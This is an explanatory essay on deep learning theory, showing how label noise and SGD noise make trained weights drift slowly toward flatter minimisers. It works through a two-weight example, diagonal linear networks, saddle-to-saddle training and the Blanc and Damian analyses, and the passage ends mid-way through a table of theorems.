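# How label noise and SGD noise bias neural networks toward flat and simple weights

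## What are label noise and SGD noise, and why would they affect the final weights?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that make the function's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks usually have far more weights than the examples can determine, so very many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. A training run ends at only one of them, and which one depends on seemingly incidental details, such as where the run starts, how large its steps are, when it stops, and what randomness enters along the way. Researchers call the resulting preference for some settings over others the *implicit bias*, or implicit regularisation, of the training procedure, because nobody wrote it into the objective.

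Nearly every practical training run saves time by computing each step on a small random sample of the data, which adds SGD noise to the steps. Some runs also add label noise by corrupting the labels on purpose, which sometimes produces a better network. In simple models, theorists can work out exactly how such noise affects the weights. Their main finding is that it can keep moving the weights long after the network has fitted its data.

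### The vocabulary of training

The *loss* is a single number for the misfit. For each example, take the squared difference (or some other measure of distance) between the network's output and the *label*, the answer that the data set supplies, and average over the examples. The *gradient* is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight. Gradient descent repeats a single move, in which the *learning rate* η is a small positive number:

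new weights = old weights − η × gradient

*Full-batch* gradient descent computes the gradient on all the examples, so it involves no randomness after initialization. As η shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/η, the path of the weights approaches a smooth curve called *gradient flow*, which is the noiseless reference case for most of the theory.

*Mini-batch stochastic gradient descent*, or mini-batch SGD, computes each step from a small random sample of the training examples, and the *batch size* is the number of examples in that sample. The mini-batch gradient equals the gradient over the full training set on average, but any single mini-batch gradient almost always differs from it. This difference is *SGD noise*, and its size depends on the weights. If the network fits every example exactly and the loss is squared error, each example's gradient is zero,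 so every mini-batch gradient is zero and there is no noise. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) point out in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that mini-batch SGD therefore stays at a perfect fit if it starts there, even if that fit does poorly on new data.

Label noise is error in the training labels. With *fresh label noise*, an example gets a newly drawn random error each time it is used. In the version that Damian and colleagues analyse, each step draws a batch, adds +σ or −σ at random to each label, computes the gradient with the altered labels, and then discards the alterations. For classification, the usual equivalent swaps the label for a wrong class with some small probability. With *fixed label noise*, the stored labels contain errors, for instance from careless annotation, that stay the same throughout training. A large enough network can fit these fixed errors,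 but no network can fit a label that keeps changing. Here, "label noise" without qualification means the fresh kind.

A network is *overparameterised* when it has more weights than it needs to fit its training data. Its *set of minimisers* contains all the weight settings that reach the lowest loss. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews the evidence that in overparameterised networks this set is typically a connected surface rather than isolated points. One reason is that different weights can compute the same function. In a network of ReLU neurons, whose output is either zero or proportional to their input, doubling the weights going into a neuron and halving the weights coming out doesn't change the network's function.

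The loss is constant along this surface, but it can rise steeply away from the surface in one place and gently in another. The *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature in every direction. Its *trace*, the sum of its diagonal entries, is the total curvature over a full set of perpendicular directions. *Sharpness* here means the trace of the Hessian at a minimiser, unless another measure is named. A flat minimiser has low sharpness.

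### Two weights and one label

The smallest example with all these ingredients has two weights. The network multiplies its input, which is always 1, by w₁ and then by w₂. The true label is 1, and the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − y)², where y is the label used at that step. With the true label, the loss is minimised when w₁w₂ = 1. This is one condition on two weights, so the minimisers form a curve, in this case a hyperbola.

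Every point on the hyperbola gives the same function, but the curvature of the loss varies along it. The Hessian there has rows (w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²), so the sharpness is w₁² + w₂². At (2, ½) the sharpness is 4.25. At (1, 1) and (−1, −1) it is 2, the lowest value on the hyperbola. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) shows the same pattern for a version of this loss, with sharp minimisers near the axes and flat ones where the two weights have equal size.

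Write r = w₁w₂ − y for the *residual*, the amount by which the output misses the label. The slopes of the loss are rw₂ and rw₁, so one step of gradient descent is

w₁ → w₁ − ηrw₂  and  w₂ → w₂ − ηrw₁.

Now follow the *imbalance* D = w₁² − w₂² through that step. Squaring the two new weights produces the same cross term, −2ηrw₁w₂, in both squares, and subtraction removes it. What remains is w₁² − w₂² plus η²r²(w₂² − w₁²). Hence

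D → D(1 − η²r²).

This identity is exact. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) uses it to study the two-weight network in detail. It matters for flatness because the sharpness on the hyperbola equals √(D² + 4), so anything that shrinks the imbalance also lowers the sharpness.

Gradient flow keeps the imbalance D at its starting value. Each step of gradient descent removes a fraction η²r² of D, and a fixed length of training takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total reduction is proportional to η and vanishes as η goes to 0. The starting position therefore determines where on the hyperbola the weights land.

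Noiseless gradient descent with a real learning rate does a little better, but only while r differs from zero. Take a start at (2, 1), where D = 3 and r = 1, with η = 0.01. A small-step formula in Hofmann's paper puts the entire reduction at about a tenth of one per cent. D ends near 2.997, the residual reaches zero, and the imbalance freezes. The sharpness is then about 3.6, though a minimiser with sharpness 2 lies further along the same curve. (Steps large enough to make the residual oscillate are another matter, since the oscillation itself keeps r away from zero.)

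Fresh label noise prevents this freeze by setting the label to 1 + σ or 1 − σ at random at each step. Even when the weights are exactly on the hyperbola, the next residual is σ or −σ, so r² = σ². The imbalance therefore keeps shrinking throughout training, multiplied by about 1 − η²σ² at every step. For normally distributed noise, Hofmann calculates the rate near the balanced point as η²σ²/(1 − η), and simulations match this rate. The extra factor of 1/(1 − η) arises because the noise also makes the weights jitter around the hyperbola, which adds to the residual. At η = 0.01, the correction is 1%.

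With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, each step multiplies D by roughly 0.9999, so D falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) in about 10,000 steps. Fitting the label is much faster. Close to the hyperbola, a noiseless step multiplies the residual by about 1 − η(w₁² + w₂²), which is 0.9575 at (2, ½) and 0.98 at (1, 1). The residual therefore falls by a factor of e every 24 to 50 steps, and the loss settles in on the order of a hundred steps. Fitting is faster because its rate is proportional to η, while the rate of flattening is proportional to η². For a run that has already reached (2, ½), the leading-order rule gives the following path.

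| Further steps | Imbalance D | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | (2.00, 0.50) | 4.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.38 | (1.38, 0.72) | 2.43 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | (1.13, 0.88) | 2.06 |
| 30,000 | 0.19 | (1.05, 0.95) | 2.01 |

After the loss has stopped falling, noise causes the weights to move gradually along the set of minimisers. This *slow drift* is almost invisible in the usual training curve. Measured against the true label, the loss hovers around 0.01 at the start of the table and around 0.005 at the end.

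### Why the pushes do not cancel

The noise is positive as often as negative, so its effects roughly average out in the direction across the hyperbola. A noisy label pushes the weights in the direction (w₂, w₁), which is perpendicular to the curve at any minimiser, and the next few steps pull them back.

The imbalance behaves differently because its change depends on r², which is the same for positive and negative residuals. Gradient flow would carry the weights along a hyperbola on which D is constant. A finite step instead follows the tangent to that hyperbola, into the region between its two branches. A step in either direction therefore reduces |D| slightly, unless it is very large. |D| grows only when η|r| exceeds √2, which at η = 0.01 would take a residual above 141 in size.

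The drift requires both steps of finite size and a residual that does not die out. With fixed label noise, the residual can still die out. If the label is stored as 1.5 by mistake, the weights converge to w₁w₂ = 1.5, the residual reaches zero and D freezes as before. Now suppose the data set holds two copies of the example with contradictory labels, 0 and 2. Full-batch descent fits their average, 1, and D freezes again. Mini-batch SGD with batch size 1 draws one of the two labels at random, so once the product is 1 its residual is always 1 or −1, exactly as under fresh label noise with σ = 1. The source of the randomness matters less than whether some setting of the weights can bring the residual to zero on every step.

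The direction of the noise does matter, though. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, ran three procedures on a two-weight problem with random inputs and noisy labels. The imbalance stayed constant under gradient descent without noise and decayed to zero under SGD. When they instead added independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to each weight, the imbalance diverged. Such noise has a component along the curve of minimisers, where no gradient pushes the weights back, so they wander along the curve at random. The common analogy of SGD as a particle that heat shakes equally in all directions would therefore give the wrong answer even for two weights.

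### A simulation of the same drift

*Learning the identity* (Arditi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by training networks to reproduce their own input. The one-dimensional case is nearly the example above, with two layers of one weight each. Each layer adds its input back to its output, as in residual networks, so a layer with weight w multiplies its input by 1 + w, called its effective weight. The product of the two effective weights has to equal 1, so the set of minimisers is again the hyperbola. At every step, the researchers drew a new input x from a standard normal distribution, added independent standard normal noise to it to make the label, and updated the weights with learning rate 0.01 and batch size 1.

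Arditi and colleagues show four runs from different starting points. Each moved quickly to the hyperbola, then slowly along it, and settled at effective weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it began. These are the two flattest points on the hyperbola, and also the points where the gradient on a single random example is smallest on average. Arditi and colleagues calculate that the expected squared length of this gradient on the hyperbola is four times the sum of the squared effective weights, which gives 17 at (2, ½) and 8 at (1, 1).

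The drift in this experiment should be faster than in the table. The loss has no factor of ½, so every gradient is twice as large. The shrinkage is proportional to the square of the gradient, so it is four times as large on average. By the same algebra, the imbalance falls by a factor of e in about 2,500 steps instead of 10,000. The agreement in one dimension does not guarantee that noise always favors flat solutions. In higher dimensions, the same researchers find that the outcome depends on how the noise is distributed over the network's outputs.

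### Three claims that need separate evidence

People often conflate three claims about noise: that it lowers sharpness, that it simplifies the network's structure, and that it improves generalisation. Simpler structure can mean more weights at zero, weight matrices of lower rank (fewer independent directions), or hidden neurons that duplicate one another. Generalisation is performance on examples outside the training data.

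Of the three claims, the two-weight network supports only the one about sharpness. Moving from (2, ½) to (1, 1) sets no weight to zero and removes no neuron. It also can't improve the predictions, because the network multiplies the input by 1 at both points. Ginsburg, who showed the drift in this setting, did not address generalisation and cited an earlier objection by Dinh and colleagues that sharp and flat minimisers can represent the same function and so score identically on a validation set. Huang and Deng likewise treat the link between flatness and generalisation as a heuristic, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change its curvature arbitrarily without changing its outputs.

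Lower sharpness is not guaranteed. In a model with several outputs, label noise can be stronger for some outputs than for others, which cannot happen in the single-output example. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied this unevenness in four models, on regression and classification tasks. The more uneven the label noise was, the sharper the solution was relative to the one found with even noise.

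Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, also tested structure and generalisation in a larger network. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each time they used an example, they replaced its label with a wrong one with probability 5, 10 or 20 per cent. Test accuracy was around 1.5 per cent higher than with plain SGD. The networks also kept more of their accuracy after pruning, which deletes a large share of the weights, and this suggests that their accuracy depended on fewer weights. Because both gains appeared together, it is unclear whether the simpler structure caused the better accuracy or the noise produced each separately. The runs used neither momentum nor weight decay, two standard aids to training, so the baseline was weaker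 than practitioners would normally use.

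## Which weights does training choose when there is no noise?

Gradient descent is biased toward some solutions even without noise, so the effect of noise has to be measured against that bias. The bias depends on the initial weights and on how the network combines its weights. In some models, gradient descent without noise tends to find sparse or low-rank solutions.

### Linear regression from zero

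Linear regression predicts a label as a weighted sum of the inputs, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …. When there are more coefficients than examples, there are usually many exact fits. For a single example with input (1, 2) and label 1, the coefficients (1, 0), (0, ½) and (−1, 1) all fit exactly, as does every other pair with β₁ + 2β₂ = 1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) converges to (0.2, 0.4).

It does so because the gradient of the squared error is proportional to the residual times the input. Every step is along (1, 2), so coefficients that start at zero remain a multiple of (1, 2), and only one multiple fits the label. With several examples, the coefficients stay in the *span* of the data, meaning they are a sum of multiples of the training inputs.

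The exact fit in the span of the training inputs also has the smallest L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. If β is this fit and β + v is any other exact fit, both give the same predictions on the training inputs, so v is perpendicular to every training input. Since β is a sum of multiples of those inputs, v is also perpendicular to β. By Pythagoras, the squared length of β + v is the squared length of β plus that of v, so β is shorter. If gradient descent starts somewhere other than zero, it reaches the exact fit nearest to its start, by the same argument applied to distance from the start.

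This argument holds whichever examples a step uses and whether or not their labels are right. Mini-batches and fresh label noise change the multiples but not the directions, so the coefficients still cannot leave the span. Noise can make them jitter, but it cannot move them towards a different exact fit. The slow drift of the two-weight network requires weights that multiply one another.

### When each coefficient is a product

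A *diagonal linear network* replaces each coefficient of linear regression with a product of two trained weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. It is equivalent to a set of two-weight networks that share one residual. The model can represent the same functions as linear regression, but gradient flow takes a different path through them.

Write gᵢ for the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Gradient flow changes uᵢ at the rate −gᵢvᵢ and vᵢ at the rate −gᵢuᵢ. As in the two-weight network, the imbalance Dᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² keeps its starting value. The coefficient itself moves at the rate

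dβᵢ/dt = −(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) gᵢ = −√(Dᵢ² + 4βᵢ²) gᵢ.

Linear regression would give −gᵢ alone, so the square root multiplies each coefficient's speed by its own factor. If every coefficient has the same imbalance D, and D is much larger than the coefficients, this factor is nearly the same constant for all of them and they follow the same path as in linear regression. If D is tiny, the factor is about 2|βᵢ|, so a coefficient that has already grown also grows faster. Small early leads compound, and a few coefficients can fit the data before the others have moved far from zero.

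Dividing by the square root and integrating from βᵢ = 0 gives an exact formula,

βᵢ = (Dᵢ/2) sinh(2sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the accumulated push on coefficient i. These pushes, taken together, lie in the span of the data, as the coefficients did in linear regression. The function sinh is almost a straight line near zero and almost exponential further out. A large D keeps 2sᵢ in the straight part, and a small D forces it into the exponential part.

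For the example with input (1, 2) and label 1, let both u weights start at a and both v weights at zero, so D = a². The formula then gives these final coefficients. Their L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values.

| Starting weight a | β₁ | β₂ | L1 norm | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.189 | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0.447 |
| 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.483 | 0.517 | 0.484 |
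| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.498 |

With large initial weights, training finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm, (0.2, 0.4). As the initial weights shrink, the result approaches the solution with the smallest L1 norm, (0, ½), which uses only one input.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues proved the general result in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) for a network in which each coefficient βᵢ is a difference of two squares, w₊² − w₋², which is the same model in rotated coordinates. All weights start at α, so every coefficient starts at zero. If gradient flow reaches an exact fit, that fit minimises the sum of α²q(βᵢ/α²) among all exact fits, where q is a fixed function with slope arcsinh(z/2). For small z, q grows like z², which gives the L2 preference. For large z, it grows like |z| log|z|, which gives the L1 preference in the limit of small α.

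Woodworth and colleagues show that a polynomially large α is enough to get close to the smallest L2 norm, but getting close to the smallest L1 norm can take an exponentially small α. For example, if the input is (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), the sparsest solution still uses only the second coefficient, but the first receives almost as strong a push. By the formula above, making the first coefficient a hundredth of the second requires a starting weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. Training from there would take a very long time, because the weights begin close to a point where the gradient vanishes. In deeper models, which use products of three or more weights, Woodworth and colleagues find that a polynomially small α is enough to get close to the smallest L1 norm.

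In linear regression, gradient flow goes to the minimiser nearest its starting point, but in the two-layer model it generally does not. Woodworth and colleagues computed the solution whose weights lie closest to the start and found that it agrees with the gradient flow solution at the two extremes of α. Between those extremes, the closest solution approaches the L1 solution much faster than the gradient flow solution does as α shrinks.

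### Lazy and rich training

At the large-weight end of the table, the network is in the *lazy regime*, also called the kernel regime. Its weights barely move relative to their size, and it acts as a linear model whose features were fixed at the start. At the small-weight end, the network is in the *rich regime*, where the features change during training. In a diagonal network, these features are the speeds √(Dᵢ² + 4βᵢ²).

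The difference matters most when the true coefficients are sparse. Suppose only r of d coefficients are non-zero and the inputs are random. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but Woodworth and colleagues note that the L1 solution predicts well once the number of examples is of order r log d, whereas the L2 solution needs order d. With five non-zero coefficients out of a thousand, the L1 solution needs tens of examples and the L2 solution about a thousand, up to constants.

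The relative size of the layers' starting weights also affects which solution training reaches. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) studied a diagonal network with two products per coefficient, set up so that they cancel at the start. In this setup, the solution depends on u² + v², where u and v are the starting weights of the two layers. Starting at u = 1 and v = 0.0001 therefore leads to the same solution as starting at u = v ≈ 0.71, even though the product uv is much smaller. In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 coefficients, five of them non-zero, the test error stayed high when the two layers' starting weights were very unequal, even when their product was very small.

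Width can also make training lazy. Woodworth and colleagues found that a wide network that multiplies two weight matrices can be lazy even when its initial output is close to zero, because its many hidden units add up to a large total weight. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard initialisations lay near the edge of the lazy regime, so the baseline for a practical network probably lies between the extremes.

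Small initial weights don't always produce sparsity. Azulay and colleagues proved that a fully connected linear network with two layers and one output reaches the solution with the smallest L2 norm in the limit where its initial weights shrink to zero. A diagonal network gives each input its own pair of weights, which lets the weights for one input grow faster than those for another. For ReLU networks, training's preference among solutions may not be an explicit function of the weights. Azulay and colleagues cite a proof by Vardi and Shamir that no such function exists for a single ReLU neuron trained with squared error.

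### What gradient flow remembers from its start

The trained weights depend on the starting weights in other networks too, not just diagonal ones. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component along this rescaling, so gradient flow cannot change the squared length of the incoming weights minus the squared length of the outgoing ones. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* that this holds at every hidden neuron, whatever the data. In a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, gradient flow thus keeps 1,000 of these differences at their initial values.

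Linear networks conserve more quantities, because their hidden units can be rotated and mixed as well as rescaled. For neighbouring layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the whole matrix W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant during training, as *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) sets out for networks of any depth. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that, in the linear and ReLU networks it analyses, no independent quantity beyond the known ones stays constant for every data set.

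Gradient descent with finite steps preserves these quantities only approximately. For factorising a low-rank matrix into two layers, Du and colleagues proved that the imbalance between the layers stays small if it starts small and the learning rate falls fast enough. The usual small random initialisation therefore leads to layers of similar size without an explicit penalty on the imbalance.

### Strong features first

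In matrix factorisation, a two-layer linear network learns weight matrices whose product reproduces a target matrix. Any matrix is a sum of pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction. The strength of a piece is its *singular value*, and the number of non-zero singular values is the matrix's *rank*.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved gradient flow for this case. They assumed uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and initial weights that line up with the target's directions. If the two layers also start equally strong, then each singular value θ of the network follows its own equation. In the units that Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, use for it, the equation is

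dθ/dt = θ(λ − θ),

where λ is the matching singular value of the target. It is the diagonal network's equation with zero imbalance, apart from a factor of two in the unit of time. The factor λ − θ is the remaining error, and the factor θ makes growth proportional to what the network has already learned. While θ is small it grows like e^(λt), so a strong feature has the larger exponent and escapes from zero first.

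A singular value that starts at θ₀ reaches half its target λ at time ln(λ/θ₀ − 1)/λ. With θ₀ = 10⁻⁶ and targets of 4, 2 and 1, the halfway times are 3.8, 7.3 and 13.8. At time 5, the network's three singular values are about 3.97, 0.02 and 0.0001, so the network is nearly rank one, and it stays that way until the second singular value grows. Researchers call this *saddle-to-saddle* training because the weights spend a long time near each of a series of saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall.

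Saxe and colleagues found that the formula approximated linear and tanh networks reasonably well when they started from small random weights, but warned that the match for non-linear networks probably depends on the task. Mini-batch noise also seems to leave the order unchanged. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) trained a six-layer linear network on a target with five non-zero singular values. Gradient descent learned them from largest to smallest, and SGD learned them in the same order but took longer. Changing the update rule can remove the order. Jacobs and Burkholz show that the optimiser Muon, which discards the relative sizes of the gradient in different directions, learns the features in parallel when it uses full batches.

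Learning strong features first does not by itself make the final network simpler. If the data determine the whole target, gradient flow eventually learns every singular value, and the order affects only the path and the result of stopping early. The order affects the final network when the data determine only part of the target, as in *matrix completion*, where the network sees some entries of a matrix and must fill in the rest. In the lazy regime, training favours the smallest sum of squared entries, so it fills the gaps with zeros. Woodworth and colleagues found that training from small initial weights comes close to minimising the sum of the singular values instead, which recovers a low-rank matrix from far fewer entries. They proved the corresponding result only for a restricted class of measurements that excludes matrix completion, so the evidence for matrix completion is experimental.

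### Classification without a minimum

The usual classification losses complicate this picture because they never reach zero. If a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss can always reduce the loss further by making the weights larger. The weights grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the *max-margin* classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026) summarise this standard result in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*. The nearest examples dominate late in training because the loss on each example falls exponentially with its distance from the boundary.

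In this limit, the starting weights no longer affect the direction of a linear classifier. Azulay and colleagues describe similar results for deep networks, where the weights approach a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that separate the classes by a given margin. They add that reaching this limit takes unrealistically small losses, even in toy problems. A real training run usually ends while the initialisation still affects the result.

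### The effect of finite steps

Real gradient descent takes steps of finite size, and this adds one more preference even without noise. Let g be the gradient of the loss L and H its Hessian. Gradient flow that runs for a time η moves the weights by −ηg + (η²/2)Hg, up to smaller terms, because the gradient changes along the way. A step of gradient descent moves them by −ηg only. The missing piece is as large as if the step had followed gradient flow on a slightly different loss,

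L + (η/4)‖g‖²,

where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, derived this correction. The extra term penalises steep places, so gradient descent takes a slightly shallower path than gradient flow does.

For the two-weight network with label 1, the modified loss is L × (1 + (η/2)(w₁² + w₂²)). The penalty is largest where the weights are most unequal, and to leading order it reproduces the small decrease in imbalance that finite steps cause there. Because the penalty is multiplied by L, it disappears once the network fits the label.

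The same holds in general. The penalty pushes on the weights with a force of size (η/2)Hg, which is zero at any minimiser because g is zero there. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this formula as a known answer for testing a method that measures such hidden penalties. Barrett and Dherin also point out that the original and modified losses have the same global minimisers, and that the correction can change which of them a run reaches only by altering the path towards them.

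Their experiments suggest that the altered path can matter in practice. Among networks that classified handwritten digits, those with larger learning rates ended with smaller gradients and higher test accuracy. When Barrett and Dherin added the penalty to the loss explicitly, an image classifier's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by more than 12 per cent. But an explicit penalty can be far stronger than η/4, so this result does not measure what small steps do unaided. At small learning rates the correction is slight, as the two-weight example showed. (Steps large enough to prevent the loss from settling fall outside this analysis.)

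At small learning rates, a noiseless run that fits its data stops at the first minimiser it reaches. This solution may already be sparse or low-rank if the initial weights were small and the architecture was suitable. If not, further training will not make it simpler, because the gradient and the finite-step correction are both zero there.

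## How does label noise make training drift toward flatter minima?

In the two-weight network, an exact rule for the imbalance showed where fresh label noise moves the weights, but most networks have no such rule. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives an argument that works for any smooth network trained with squared error. The noise makes the weights jitter across the valley around the set of minimisers. Because the steepness of the valley's walls changes along its floor, this jitter produces a steady push along the floor. The derivation below uses the constants of Damian and colleagues, who extended the argument in 2021.

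### Noise that matches the curvature

Let fᵢ be the network's output on example i, and let the loss L be the average of ½(fᵢ − yᵢ)² over the training set. The gradient ∇fᵢ measures how sensitive that output is to each weight. Differentiating the loss twice gives a Hessian with two parts,

H = average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + average of (fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ.

At a perfect fit every residual is zero, so the second part vanishes and the trace of H is the average of ‖∇fᵢ‖². The sharpness of a perfect fit is therefore the average squared sensitivity of the outputs to the weights.

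Now draw a batch of B examples and add +σ or −σ at random to each label. Each altered label adds ±(σ/B)∇fᵢ to the mini-batch gradient. These additions average to zero. Their covariance, the matrix that records their variance in every direction, is

(σ²/B) × average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ = (σ²/B)H.

Label noise is therefore strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. It has no component along the set of minimisers, because no fᵢ changes along that set. At a perfect fit, the random choice of examples adds no further noise.

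### Jitter across the valley

Take one direction across the valley, with curvature h, and let u be the displacement from the minimiser in that direction. Each step shrinks the displacement and adds a random kick:

u → (1 − ηh)u + kick, where the kick has variance η²σ²h/B.

This is a discrete *Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process*, a random walk with a pull towards a centre that grows in proportion to the distance from it. A free random walk spreads without limit, but the pull makes this one settle into a cloud of fixed width. To find the width, look for a variance s that a step leaves unchanged:

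s = (1 − ηh)²s + η²σ²h/B.

Writing λ = ησ²/B, the solution is s = λ/(2 − ηh).

At small learning rates, this variance is λ/2 regardless of the curvature. A steeper direction receives stronger kicks but also a stronger pull, and the two effects cancel. In the two-weight network with η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the typical kick is 0.021 at (2, ½) and 0.014 at (1, 1), yet the standard deviation of the jitter is about 0.071 at both points. If the kicks were equally strong in every direction, the jitter would be wider where the valley is shallower.

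### From jitter to drift

The simplest valley has one coordinate u across it and one coordinate v along it, with loss ½h(v)u². Every point with u = 0 is a minimiser, and h(v) is the curvature there. The slope of this loss along the valley is

½h′(v)u².

The slope is zero on the valley floor. Gradient descent moves v towards smaller h on both sides of the floor because u appears squared. Since u² averages λ/2, the average slope is (λ/4)h′(v).

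The same calculation works in many dimensions. Let ξ be the displacement from a minimiser. The gradient at the displaced point is

Hξ + ½∇³L(ξ, ξ) + smaller terms,

where ∇³L, the third derivative of the loss, describes how the Hessian changes from place to place. The first term averages to zero because ξ does. The second contains products of pairs of displacements. Products of displacements in two different principal directions average to zero, while the square of the displacement in each curved direction averages λ/2. What remains is (λ/4) times the gradient of tr H. Across the valley, the restoring pull balances this push after a tiny shift. Along the valley nothing opposes it, so it accumulates step after step:

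average step along the set of minimisers = −(η²σ²/4B) × (gradient of tr H along the set).

The jitter also raises the loss. A displacement u in a direction of curvature h raises it by ½hu², so the average increase, summed over all directions, is (λ/4) tr H. The drift moves the weights to places where the same amount of jitter raises the loss less. In the two-weight network, the loss hovered at this level during the drift.

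We can also check the drift at (2, ½), where the gradient of the sharpness w₁² + w₂² is (4, 1) and its component along the hyperbola is (3.53, −0.88). Multiplying this component by −η²σ²/4 gives an average step of (−0.000088, +0.000022). The step lowers the imbalance w₁² − w₂² by 0.000375, which is η²σ² times its current value of 3.75, as in the earlier rule.

A set of minimisers can also be a closed curve. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) includes a simulation with label noise of ±0.5 and a loss on two weights whose minimisers form an ellipse. SGD first reached the ellipse and then moved along it towards flatter points. For this loss, the sharpness at the end of an axis of half-length a is 4/a², so the flattest minimisers are the two ends of the longer axis.

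Papers give different constants for the drift. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) gives a factor of ½ in its informal introduction and ¼ in its formal result. The ¼ is correct, because the introduction uses twice the true variance of the jitter. Blanc and colleagues define the loss without a factor of ½, which doubles every gradient and makes the drift four times as fast at the same η.

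### Two time scales

Larger networks have the same two time scales as the two-weight network. Fitting takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, and flattening takes a number proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate ten times smaller, fitting therefore takes ten times as many steps and flattening takes a hundred times as many. Increasing the batch size B also slows flattening, in proportion to B, but does not change the time scale of fitting.

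Blanc and colleagues saw the two phases when they trained a two-layer ReLU network to fit a curve through a few points. Without label noise, training converged to a curve about 5.2 long. With label noise, the training loss first fell close to zero, and the curve then shortened to about 4.3 over a much longer period. In their 2026 review, Huang and Deng likewise describe label-noise SGD as fluctuating across the minimisers, much like an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, while drifting more slowly along them.

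The training loss levels off after a few multiples of 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate. If η is small, a practitioner who stops training at that point will get little of the drift toward flatter minima.

### How the learning rate changes the penalty

The factor of ¼ relies on the approximation s = λ/2. Damian and colleagues keep the exact variance λ/(2 − ηh). The push then becomes the gradient of λR, where

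R = −(1/(2η)) tr log(1 − (η/2)H).

The logarithm acts separately on each eigenvalue of H, that is, on the curvature in each of its principal directions. An eigenvalue h contributes

−(1/(2η)) log(1 − ηh/2) = h/4 + ηh²/16 + η²h³/48 + …

As η shrinks, every term after the first approaches zero and R approaches ¼ tr H. At larger η the later terms matter, and they penalise one large eigenvalue more than several small ones with the same sum. The table compares the exact penalty, and the push from a small change in h, with their small-η values.

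| ηh | Penalty relative to h/4 | Push relative to the small-η push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.005 | 1.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 2 |
| 1.8 | 2.56 | 10 |
| 1.98 | 4.65 | 100 |

At ηh = 2 gradient descent becomes unstable in that direction, because each step lands as far beyond the minimiser as it started from it. As η approaches 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, that eigenvalue's term grows without limit and dominates R. The penalty therefore changes gradually from the total curvature to the largest curvature. (Divided by its logarithmic growth factor, R approaches a quarter of the largest eigenvalue; the paper's formula for this limit omits the quarter.) Because the growth is slow, in a network with thousands of moderate eigenvalues the largest one dominates the value of R only very close to the limit, although it dominates the push on the weights much sooner.

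The two-weight network can be used to check R. At (1, 1) its only non-zero eigenvalue is 2, so R predicts a drift 1/(1 − η) times as fast as the small-η formula does. Hofmann obtained the same correction in 2026 from the imbalance rule, without using R.

Hofmann's analysis also shows that the formula fails at η = 1, where the predicted rate is infinite but the true rate is finite. For weak noise, Hofmann calculates that the imbalance there shrinks by a fraction of about 0.68σ per step, in proportion to σ instead of σ². In simulations near η = 1, the measured rate was within 1 per cent of the prediction when σ was 0.01, but 35 per cent above it when σ was 0.08.

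### What the theorems guarantee

The derivation so far is heuristic because it assumes the jitter has reached a steady state even as the valley beneath it changes, and it drops the smaller terms of an expansion around a single minimiser. Three groups have turned it into theorems, which cover different lengths of training.

| | Start | Learning rate | Duration | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanc and colleagues | Within η^0.5 of a perfect fit | Small enough for the given minimiser | η^−1.6 steps | The weights move by at least the order of η^0.4, unless sharpness has zero slope along the set |
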